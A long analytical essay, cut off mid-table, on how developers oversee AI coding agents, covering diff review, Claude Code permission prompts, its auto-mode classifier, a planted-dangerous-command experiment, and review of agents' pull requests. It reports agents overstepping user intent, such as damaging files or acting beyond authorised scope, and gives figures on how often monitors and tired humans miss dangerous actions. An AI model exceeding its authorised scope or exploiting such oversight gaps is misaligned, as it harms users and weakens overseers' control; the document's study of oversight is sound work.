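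Suppose an online shop has a function, `parcel_weight`, that returns a weight in grams. A developer asks an agent to make it return kilograms and to update the rest of the project. The agent changes the function's own file, nine files that call it and two test files, 12 in all. But it searches only the `shop` folder, so it misses a thirteenth file, in the `jobs` folder, that calculates postage for overseas parcels. That file still divides the function's result by 1,000 to convert grams to kilograms.

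Before the change, the function returned 2,500 for a parcel of 2,500 grams, and the overseas script divided that by 1,000 to get 2.5 kilograms. Now the function returns 2.5, but the script still divides by 1,000, so the shop charges postage for a parcel of 2.5 grams. Nothing crashes, because 0.0025 is a valid number, and the tests pass because none of them covers overseas postage.

Say each of the 12 files has 15 changed lines, or 180 in total. A developer who reads them at the pace the Cisco guidelines allow, about 7 seconds a line, will spend 21 minutes and find every line correct. The "Undo" button helps only if the developer abandons the whole change. Undoing one hunk could make things worse, since any of the nine callers would go wrong in the same way if it went back to expecting grams. The inspection time per line looks healthy, but the developer spent all of it on lines that didn't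 contain the error.

Other checks would catch the fault. Most editors can list every place that uses a function, which would include the overseas script, and a test of overseas postage would fail. The developer could also see in the agent's log that it never searched `jobs`. Kumar's participants often watched the agent gather information as it worked, but they went back to examine that step after only 7 percent of its responses. A developer making the change by hand would know where they had looked for callers, but one who relies on the agent's search can't tell from the diff where it looked.

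*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes one possible aid, a live graph of the project inside the editor. In a user study, people with the graph scored about the same on the main comprehension test as people without it, but they better understood how parts of the project were related. The researchers suggest that such a graph could accompany a diff in code review, but they didn't test this. In the parcel example, a line on the graph between `parcel_weight` and the overseas script would at least give the developer a reason to open the script.

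### What developers read, and what they ran instead

In early 2025, Kumar and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in open-source projects that nearly all of them had contributed to. The developers followed the agent live during 95 percent of the responses that changed code. They read the diff after 67 percent of those responses and the agent's explanation after 31 percent. They read both after 23 percent, so after about a quarter they read neither, and their only inspection was watching the agent work.

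After the agent had changed code, the developers rejected code only 10 percent of the time, and they returned to a checkpoint in only 15 percent of the issues. When they disliked an edit, they usually left it in place and asked for another. In 52 percent of their requests for code, they asked the agent to refine something it had already written. Counting clicks on "Keep" and "Undo" would therefore miss most of their criticism.

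The developers also stopped the agent early in 39 percent of responses with more than three actions, such as edits or commands, compared with 9 percent of shorter responses. This may mean they were warier when the agent did more, but longer responses also give people more time to press the stop button. The difference is still some evidence against the idea that developers simply give up when there is a lot to follow.

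Developers who gave the agent a whole issue at once resolved 38 percent of their issues, while those who split the work into steps and checked each one before asking for the next resolved 83 percent. The sample was small, and the developers chose their own approach. An issue counted as resolved if the developer was satisfied with the result, whether or not anyone else had checked it.

Running the program was the main alternative to reading the code. Kumar's participants ran or debugged it themselves in 21 of the 33 issues. Novices may leave even that to the agent. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students who regularly used Copilot tried both Copilot and OpenHands, an open-source agent they used through a web page. They spent 40 minutes with each tool on the same type of task, such as fixing a bug in a large project. The students ran the code themselves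 when using Copilot, but with OpenHands they tended to ask the agent to run it and then explain what it had done. One student asked which folder the changes were in, which suggests they hadn't looked at the diff. Another complained to the agent about getting 10 files of more than 1,000 lines each.

The students nevertheless solved 60 percent of the tasks correctly with the agent, compared with 25 percent with Copilot. For the tasks they got right, the time they spent fell from 25.1 minutes with Copilot to 12.5 with the agent. The 12.5 minutes covers the gaps between the agent stopping and starting again, so it includes both reading its output and writing the next request. Fifty-five percent of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, but with only 20 students this preference was not statistically significant.

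Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. They found that professionals don't "vibe code", which means trusting the AI and not reading its code carefully. They observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years of professional experience. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working within their own area of expertise. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions, refused some of the software packages it proposed installing, and checked whether the running program behaved properly. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations.

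This seems to conflict with the behavior of Kumar's participants, who were also professionals, mostly in familiar projects, and who left a quarter of the agent's changes unread. Part of the difference is that Kumar and colleagues recorded what happened after each response, while Huang and colleagues classified each person. "Control" also includes planning the work, limiting what the agent may do and testing the result, as well as reading the code, so the three who didn't read the code still count as being in control.

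The size of the requests probably matters more. Huang's participants gave the agent a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two of them had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. These developers could read everything because they kept each request small, so their care is weak evidence of how they would treat a 12-file change that arrived all at once. The survey can't show that either, because it relied on developers' own accounts and a narrow sample. The researchers recruited people active in AI projects on GitHub, and about 6 percent replied.

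Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers took shortcuts. Some trusted the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. A developer using any of these shortcuts would have approved the parcel change, which had a sensible plan, passing tests and a tidy list of files. The same developers could be strict when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of what they called serious software, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

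Reading every line isn't always enough, either. One interviewee had used an agent to ship a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, as any record of the review would show, and the lines "looked legit", but they admitted that they were no judge of Go.

These observations are already dated. Kumar's and Chen's participants used Claude models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and Dhanorkar's interviews took place that summer. Agents now make fewer mistakes, so developers have less reason to read each diff. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users in August and September 2026. The freedom developers gave their agents varied much more from person to person than from one development activity to another, so a team's oversight may depend heavily on which developer is using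 the agent. Many respondents still said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 61 percent of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking at it closely.

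## Permission prompts and plans in Claude Code

Wu and colleagues found that many developers look less closely at an agent's commands than at its code. Much of the evidence on how people handle those commands comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It runs in editors and in the terminal, a window for typing commands, and can work for hours on one request. Until August 2026, however, it normally stopped to ask permission before each file edit and almost every command.

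If Claude Code made the 12-file change to parcel weights in this way, the developer would answer at least 12 prompts for the edits and another each time the agent ran the tests. None of these prompts would show that the agent had missed the overseas postage script, because searching the project needs no permission and a prompt appears only for something the agent is about to do.

### What a prompt shows

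In Anthropic's example, an agent is about to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The developer can answer yes, no, or yes with a request not to be asked again about commands that begin with `npm test`. A developer who answers no can add a reason, which the agent takes into account as it continues. If no reason is given, the agent stops.

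Other commands are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show the script. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some reports involved both. These reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

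*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that, across agent products, prompts for single commands gave users the least information, while previews of edits and written plans gave them the most. The command prompts usually showed the raw command on one line. A single command can therefore be quick to read but hard to judge. Because one line can delete a database, time per line is a poor measure here.

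### Rules, modes and plans

A developer who chooses "don't ask again" creates an allow-rule, which permits all future commands that match a pattern. The rule `Bash(npm test *)` covers running the tests in that project (Bash is the program that carries out typed commands). Developers can also write their own rules, and some are much broader. `Bash(python:*)` allows every command that starts with `python`. Since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, that rule permits almost anything. Ask-rules force a prompt and deny-rules forbid an action, and both override allow-rules.

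The permission mode decides what happens to actions that no rule covers. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six.

| Mode | What happens without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | The agent reads files and runs a fixed set of read-only commands |
| Accept edits | It also edits, moves and deletes files inside the project |
| Plan | It explores the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the code |
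| Auto | A classifier reviews most commands in place of the user |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly every action runs unchecked |

In plan mode, the developer approves an approach before the agent changes any code. They can approve the plan and review each edit, or approve it and let the agent proceed in auto mode, in which case the plan may be their last decision until the work is finished. They can also choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change, or open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it themselves.

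### Auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. On August 7, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. An update on October 22 extended the default to most other Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. By late November, current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, though organisations could turn it off.

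When the agent proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except allow-rules as broad as the Python one, because those would let the riskiest commands run unchecked. It then allows most file reads and edits inside the project. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the classifier worked at its launch in March. It read the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision. It first ran a fast check designed to flag actions readily. If the check flagged an action, the classifier reviewed it again, this time reasoning before deciding.

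Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and adding the second check cut this to 0.4 percent. Anthropic had also collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast check alone missed 6.6 percent of these dangerous actions, but adding the second check raised this to 17 percent.

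When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In auto mode, a classifier checks commands in place of the developer, but it doesn't check whether the code is correct. Most edits to project files get neither a prompt nor a classifier review, because the developer can examine them later in the project's history. By default, the classifier stops the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

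### What users approved

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, which Anthropic took as a sign that many people were approving by reflex.

As with code review, the approval rate alone can't show how careful users are, because careful and careless users approve almost equally often when danger is rare. Users rejected 3 percent of prompts, and if only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, they must have rejected most of those for other reasons, such as a clumsy approach. The rise in approvals from 93 to 97 percent could come from better agents or from less careful users.

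Users' settings are stronger evidence that they were tired of prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the terminal version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had rules like the Python one, which allow nearly as much. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one. If they are shares of the users with rules, about half did.

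Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In those sessions, users had almost stopped checking individual actions before auto mode became the default.

Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permissions, and 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with only 16 participants, 3 said they read prompts carefully and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them.

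Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who give agents more freedom also run into more problems.

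### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Planting a dangerous command avoids the problem with approval rates, because the researchers know which answer is right. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

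The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
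|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Now suppose a command runs only if both the classifier and the tester allow it. Together they stop

(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

The classifier alone stops 89.0 percent, so adding the human stops about 0.6 percentage points more, or one more dangerous command in every 176. For that, someone would have to answer a prompt for every command the classifier allowed, including the harmless ones.

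The testers also did worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, where their review was most needed. They refused only 5.2 percent of these (6 of 116), compared with 14.6 percent of the commands it blocked (137 of 937). If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some of the dangerous commands were probably hard for both the testers and the classifier to detect.

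The order of the checks also matters. If the classifier only flagged commands and people who behaved like these testers made the final decision, they would approve 800 of the 937 flagged commands. A warning might make them more careful, but the experiment didn't test this. Claude Code instead blocks the command and reports the block to the agent, though the user can still overrule many blocks.

The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they answer more of them. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some of the drop may come from differences between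 people, since testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random.

### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers had none of their own files to lose. A command that would wreck a real project might do no damage that mattered on a machine built for a study, so some testers may have recognised the danger and approved it anyway. A developer at work has more reason to be careful and knows, for instance, which database holds customer records. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

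Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, among many harmless ones. Unwanted actions were more common in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant as it carried out 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task. People who had to allow or deny every action themselves blocked 59.6 percent of the seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

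Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions rather than commands, so rarity isn't the only difference between the experiments. Their decisions also depended strongly on how unwelcome an action looked. Of the 34 people who decided on every action themselves, 27 blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but only 4 blocked an unrequested call to the airport. People can do much better than 13.6 percent in other conditions, but those conditions are unlike everyday use of Claude Code, where dangerous commands are probably even rarer than one per session.

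Another group in Yan's study saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged for review, including all seven unwanted ones. They blocked 53.9 percent of those seven, so removing most of the harmless prompts didn't make people noticeably better at blocking the unwanted actions.

Anthropic's experiment also didn't measure how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous one and looked perfect. The best available figure for false alarms is the 0.4 percent from March. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a classifier with that false-alarm rate and the 89 percent catch rate from August would stop about 9 of the 10 and also block about 40 harmless actions. Those false alarms are tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do the job.

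The classifier does much worse when an action is wrong only because the user didn't want it. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code maintenance jobs such as deleting old files. Many requests left out a limit the user had in mind, such as deleting only the user's own files. The classifier allowed 13 of 24 actions outside the intended limits and blocked 19 of 52 actions within them. When the researchers wrote the limits into the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the classifier allowed 8 percent of the forbidden actions and blocked 2 percent of the permitted ones.

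A human reader adds the most when a rule hasn't been stated, because the person who made the request knows the rule and a classifier can't be expected to enforce it. Anthropic's experiment gave testers little chance to use such knowledge, since its commands were dangerous on their face. Anthropic's March analysis also suggests that this knowledge matters. In most of the misses examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

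Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged all of them. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

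Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto-mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Auto mode has a lower rate of serious harm per session only if its sessions are flagged less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 / 2.4), and Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates.

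Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let the agent run longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also built the classifier it was testing, and its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of different ones.

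Still, only a very large bias could reverse the main result. If developers caught four times as many of these commands in their own projects as the testers did, they would catch about 54 percent, far below the classifier's 89 percent. For plainly dangerous commands, the classifier is very probably better than routine clicking. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, agreed that it was the better option but pointed out that it would still let 11 percent through. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he said he would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

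There is much less evidence that the classifier is better than a person who stops to think. In March, Anthropic advised against substituting auto mode for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when a session involves live infrastructure. Wu's survey suggests that his caution may not be typical. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

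### Why users reject so many plans

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. This looks like evidence that people scrutinise larger units of work more closely, since a plan covers far more than a single command. Anthropic cites the figure as a sign that users push back more often on some dialogs than on others.

Part of the difference comes from what "no" means in each dialog. Choosing "No, keep planning" is the normal way to ask for changes, so a developer who likes most of a plan but wants one step removed may count as rejecting it. If users eventually approved every plan, a 39 percent rejection rate would mean

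0.39 / 0.61 ≈ 0.64

rejections for each approval. In other words, the figure is what one would see if every plan went ahead after an average of about two-thirds of a round of revision. Kumar's participants usually asked for another edit instead of rejecting the first one. In plan mode, the same kind of criticism counts as a rejection.

Plans also give people more to disagree with. People rarely have a reason to refuse `npm test`, but two competent developers may well prefer different ways to restructure a program. The rejection rate depends on how many proposals deserve rejection as well as on how carefully people read them. Users would reject about 39 percent of plans if 40 percent needed changes and they noticed nearly all of those cases, or if 80 percent needed changes and they noticed only half. Telling these cases apart would take an experiment with planted faults, which Anthropic ran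 for commands but does not report running for plans.

Plans and commands differ in more than size. A plan explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, whereas developers often have to work out a command's effects themselves. Plans also arrive less often, and a developer who switches to plan mode has usually decided to think about the approach. Any of these differences could explain why developers give plans closer attention. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach, which a plain "no" to a command doesn't do.

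The figure shows that Claude Code users don't approve every dialog they see. Those who asked for a change must have read at least part of the plan, which is evidence against the idea that developers always pay less attention as the unit they approve gets larger. The figure doesn't measure how closely users later read the code, and a sound plan can still lead to faulty code, as in the parcel example.

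### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Developers can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined this in Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

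More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users, with about ten sessions behind them, interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work, and had not given up oversight.

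That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Users who have turned off prompts can no longer object by answering no, so they press stop instead. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The study compares averages for users with different amounts of experience, so it doesn't show that the people who approve everything automatically are the same ones who interrupt.

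Most interruptions probably had little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In the largest group, 32 percent, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is a good way to redirect work that is going off course, but users are unlikely to react in time to stop a command that deletes files in a fraction of a second.

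Claude Code can also stop on its own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The February study described these pauses as an important kind of oversight. Auto mode now encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so it removes some of these pauses along with the permission prompts.

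Monitoring also requires someone to be watching. Most turns in the study were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Auto mode has made much longer unattended runs practical. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about starting an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready when it finished.

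## Pull requests written in the background

Background agents run on a remote machine, and the developer's next decision comes when a finished pull request arrives. This suits work left running overnight, when the developer can't watch the agent or stop it. GitHub Copilot's coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Cursor's cloud agents and Cognition's Devin all work this way, although some of these companies also offer agents that run on the developer's own machine.

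### One task, from issue to merge

Suppose the online shop's developer gives the parcel-weight change to a background agent. The developer, now the operator, writes an issue asking for `parcel_weight` to return kilograms and for the rest of the project to match, and assigns it to the agent. The service starts a sandbox, a temporary machine with its own copy of the project. The agent searches the code there, edits 12 files, runs the tests, fixes any failures and runs the tests again. It then writes a description and opens a pull request. The project's automatic checks run, a reviewer comments or approves, the agent makes any changes the reviewer requests, and someone merges the result.

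Deleting a file inside the sandbox destroys only a copy, so the agent seldom needs to ask for permission. In Claude Code's manual mode, the same change took at least 12 permission prompts for the edits alone. With the background agent, the operator may make no decisions between writing the issue and receiving the pull request, and one approval covers the whole change.

The reviewer has four things to go on.

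| What the reviewer gets | In the parcel example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A summary of the switch to kilograms and the nine updated callers | The fact that the agent searched only the `shop` folder |
| Diff | 180 changed lines in 12 files, all correct | The overseas postage script, which didn't change |
| Test results | Every test passes | Overseas postage, which no test covers |
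| Session log | Every search and command, including the search of `shop` | The operator's reason for wanting kilograms |

Only the log contains a clue to the fault, and a reviewer has little reason to open it when everything else looks right.

The diff also doesn't show the designs the agent rejected. The agent could have left `parcel_weight` alone and added a second function that returns kilograms, which would have kept the overseas script working. If the shop wanted kilograms only because a new courier's system requires them, that would have been the better design. But a reviewer who doesn't know about the courier can't tell from the diff that a smaller change would have been enough.

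Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads and found many complaints about reviewing AI-generated code. One programmer said it is harder because "you're reconstructing intent". Others thought tidy, idiomatic code makes reviewers less careful. These are practitioners' opinions, which the researchers turned into hypotheses for others to test.

Since February 2026, Cursor's agents have been able to supply a fifth kind of evidence. They can run the software they have changed, click through it in a browser and attach a video to the pull request. A video of a domestic order with the right postage would be good evidence that domestic orders work, but the agent would have to try an overseas order to reveal the overseas fault.

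### Cursor's "third era"

In a 2026 essay, Cursor's chief executive divided AI programming into three eras. According to the summary on daily.dev, these are Tab completion, agents that respond to prompts while the developer waits, and cloud agents that work alone for longer. In the third era, developers define problems, run several agents in parallel and review what comes back. As evidence, the essay reports that Cursor has twice as many agent users as Tab users and that autonomous cloud agents create 35 percent of the company's own pull requests.

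The two-to-one ratio matches the one InfoQ reported in April, but it counts everyone who uses an agent, including people who watch one work in the editor, so it is evidence for the second era more than the third. The 35 percent figure does describe background agents, but it comes from a single company that makes and sells them, and it counts pull requests, which can be one line long or a thousand. Neither figure measures how closely anyone reads the results.

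Cursor's *Insights Lab* has data on wider use of its cloud agents in June 2026. About a third of conversations with a single turn led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations with 12 or more turns. Developers merged 67 percent of the pull requests from the shortest conversations and 59 percent of those from the longest. Multiplying the shares gives the chance that a conversation ends in a merge:

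one turn: 0.33 × 0.67 ≈ 0.22

12 or more turns: at least 0.80 × 0.59 ≈ 0.47

These users left a third or more of the pull requests unmerged. The longer conversations also show that background work isn't always unattended. An operator who has exchanged 12 messages with an agent may know the change well, but if they did so in Cursor, someone looking at the pull request on GitHub might see no sign of the exchange.

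### How often a person takes part

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests from GitHub. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) identified agents' work by looking for a branch (a separate line of work) whose name began with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`, for Devin's GitHub account, or for a line crediting Claude as co-author. This method misses agents' work if the operator has removed those traces. Much of the data dates from 2025, when agents were considerably weaker.

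*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, published in May 2026, compared 9,616 agent-written pull requests with 5,574 human-written ones from the same projects. Of the agents' pull requests, 71.08 percent received a review, but in 57.63 percent of those cases all the reviewers were agents. The share with any recorded human review was therefore

0.7108 × (1 − 0.5763) ≈ 0.301

or about 30 percent. For human-written pull requests it was 30.8 percent, almost the same. In the study's full sample of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, which includes projects with no human-written ones to compare, the share was only 15.9 percent. That lower figure probably reflects the kinds of project that use agents more than any tendency to wave agents' work through.

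People did write different things to agents, though. About 26 percent of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. The study counted most of the rest as human review, including brief remarks such as "lgtm". Dividing those comments by the number of pull requests gives

agent-written: 4,164 / 9,616 ≈ 0.43 per pull request

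human-written: 4,128 / 5,574 ≈ 0.74 per pull request

Agents' pull requests received about 40 percent fewer human review comments each, although a person took part equally often. The study didn't adjust for size or difficulty, so simpler changes could account for some of the gap. Its categories may also exaggerate the difference. A reviewer who tells Copilot to fix a crash on an empty list has read the code and found a fault, but that comment would count as steering the agent rather than review under the study's rules.

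When only agents review code, the review may not be independent. Zhong, Noei and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations about particular blocks of code from 300 open-source projects for *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). An agent started the review of agent-written code in 928 of these conversations, and in 872 of those the agent was reviewing its own work. Across the dataset, developers adopted 16.6 percent of agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5 percent of people's. Some companies, including Anthropic, have since built more deliberate systems of machine review.

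In public projects linked to AI development, Bodkin and colleagues found that pull requests with detectable AI use were less likely to get a review from another human, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that it came from a small number of prolific people. Among "fleet operators", whose many pull requests the researchers counted separately, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. The volume of work from one person may therefore matter more than whether an AI wrote it, since a colleague probably can't review forty pull requests a day from the same person.

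### Merged without a visible exchange

Acceptance rates vary so much between studies that they are of little use as a measure of oversight. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Projects accepted 83.8 percent of them, compared with 91.0 percent of pull requests that the same developers made without it. Of the accepted pull requests, 54.9 percent of those made with Claude Code and 58.5 percent of those made without it were merged without revision. Because Claude Code ran in the terminal, developers were often present while it worked, so these results are a poor guide to background agents.

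The same study found that about 40 percent of Claude Code's merged pull requests served more than one purpose, such as adding a feature and restructuring old code, compared with 12 percent of the human-written ones. A reviewer who wants only the feature has to either approve both changes or ask for the pull request to be split.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, checked 364 merged and 353 rejected pull requests by hand for signs of human involvement. They drew this sample from 9,799 closed pull requests by five agents, a set that already excluded those on which only bots had commented. In 288 of the merged pull requests (79.1 percent), no reviewer asked for a revision or added code before the merge. In 28 the agent revised its work after feedback, in another 28 a reviewer added code, and the remaining 20 were unclear.

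The average conceals very large differences between agents. The table sets them beside acceptance rates from two samples.

| Agent | Merged, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Merged, Peralta and colleagues | Merged with no feedback loop, Peralta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 90% | 71% | 165 of 167 |
| Cursor | 54% | 71% | 30 of 33 |
| Claude Code | 76% | 61% | 8 of 8 |
| Devin | 38% | 54% | 74 of 107 |
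| GitHub Copilot | 69% | 59% | 11 of 49 |

Cursor has the second-lowest acceptance rate in one sample and the highest in the other. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used only Python projects, while Peralta's team used more popular projects in any language, so the choice of projects affects the result.

The last column is harder to explain by the choice of projects, and the agents' workflows probably account for much of it. Copilot's agent opens a draft pull request early and works there, so requests for changes leave a public record. In Codex's web version, the operator can review the finished diff and ask for corrections before a pull request exists. The same feedback could therefore show up in the data for Copilot but not for Codex.

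When a pull request goes through without a feedback loop or is approved without comments, the reviewer may have read it carefully or not at all. Peralta and colleagues found that when reviewers did step in, they mostly dealt with missing tests, settings for the automatic checks and local conventions, and seldom with what the code was supposed to do.

Rejections aren't reliable evidence of scrutiny either, because a project may close agents' pull requests just to clear out duplicates or abandoned work. Only 35.7 percent of the rejected pull requests had clearly failed on technical grounds. 31.2 percent were duplicates, trials, abandoned work or similar, and the other 33.1 percent were closed for no visible reason.

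The evidence on bugs is more reassuring. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. If light review were letting through a lot of bad code, this comparison should show some sign of it, though it can include only the bugs that somebody later found. Agents also tended to get repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are easier to do correctly.

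### Is the operator the author or a reviewer?

An operator who reads an agent's pull request counts as a second reader, and so as a reviewer, only if the agent is considered the author. If the operator is considered the author and the agent a tool, often nobody else has reviewed the change.

Whether GitHub's records show an operator as a reviewer is largely a side effect of which account opened the pull request. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, so an operator who approves one appears as a human reviewer. Codex and Claude Code often work through the operator's account, and GitHub doesn't let people approve pull requests they opened themselves, so an operator can read every line without leaving a review on record.

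Review coverage depends heavily on whether operators count as reviewers. If 40 of 100 merged pull requests had only the operator's review, about the share that Agarwal and colleagues found, and another 14 had no human review, coverage would be 86 percent with operators counted and 46 percent without them.

The operator can reasonably be counted as a reviewer. They didn't write the code, so they come to it fairly fresh, and they know better than anyone what it was meant to do. If the agent had misunderstood the request and converted the weights to pounds, the operator would be the most likely to notice. But review by a second person works partly because that person knows different things. An operator who forgot about overseas postage when writing the issue will probably forget it again when reading the diff, while the colleague who maintains the overseas script might remember it.

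Counting the people who have read the code may be more useful than deciding what to call them. The table assumes that anyone who records a review has read the change, so it probably overcounts readers.

| How the change was made and merged | Recorded human review | People who know the code |
|---|---|---|
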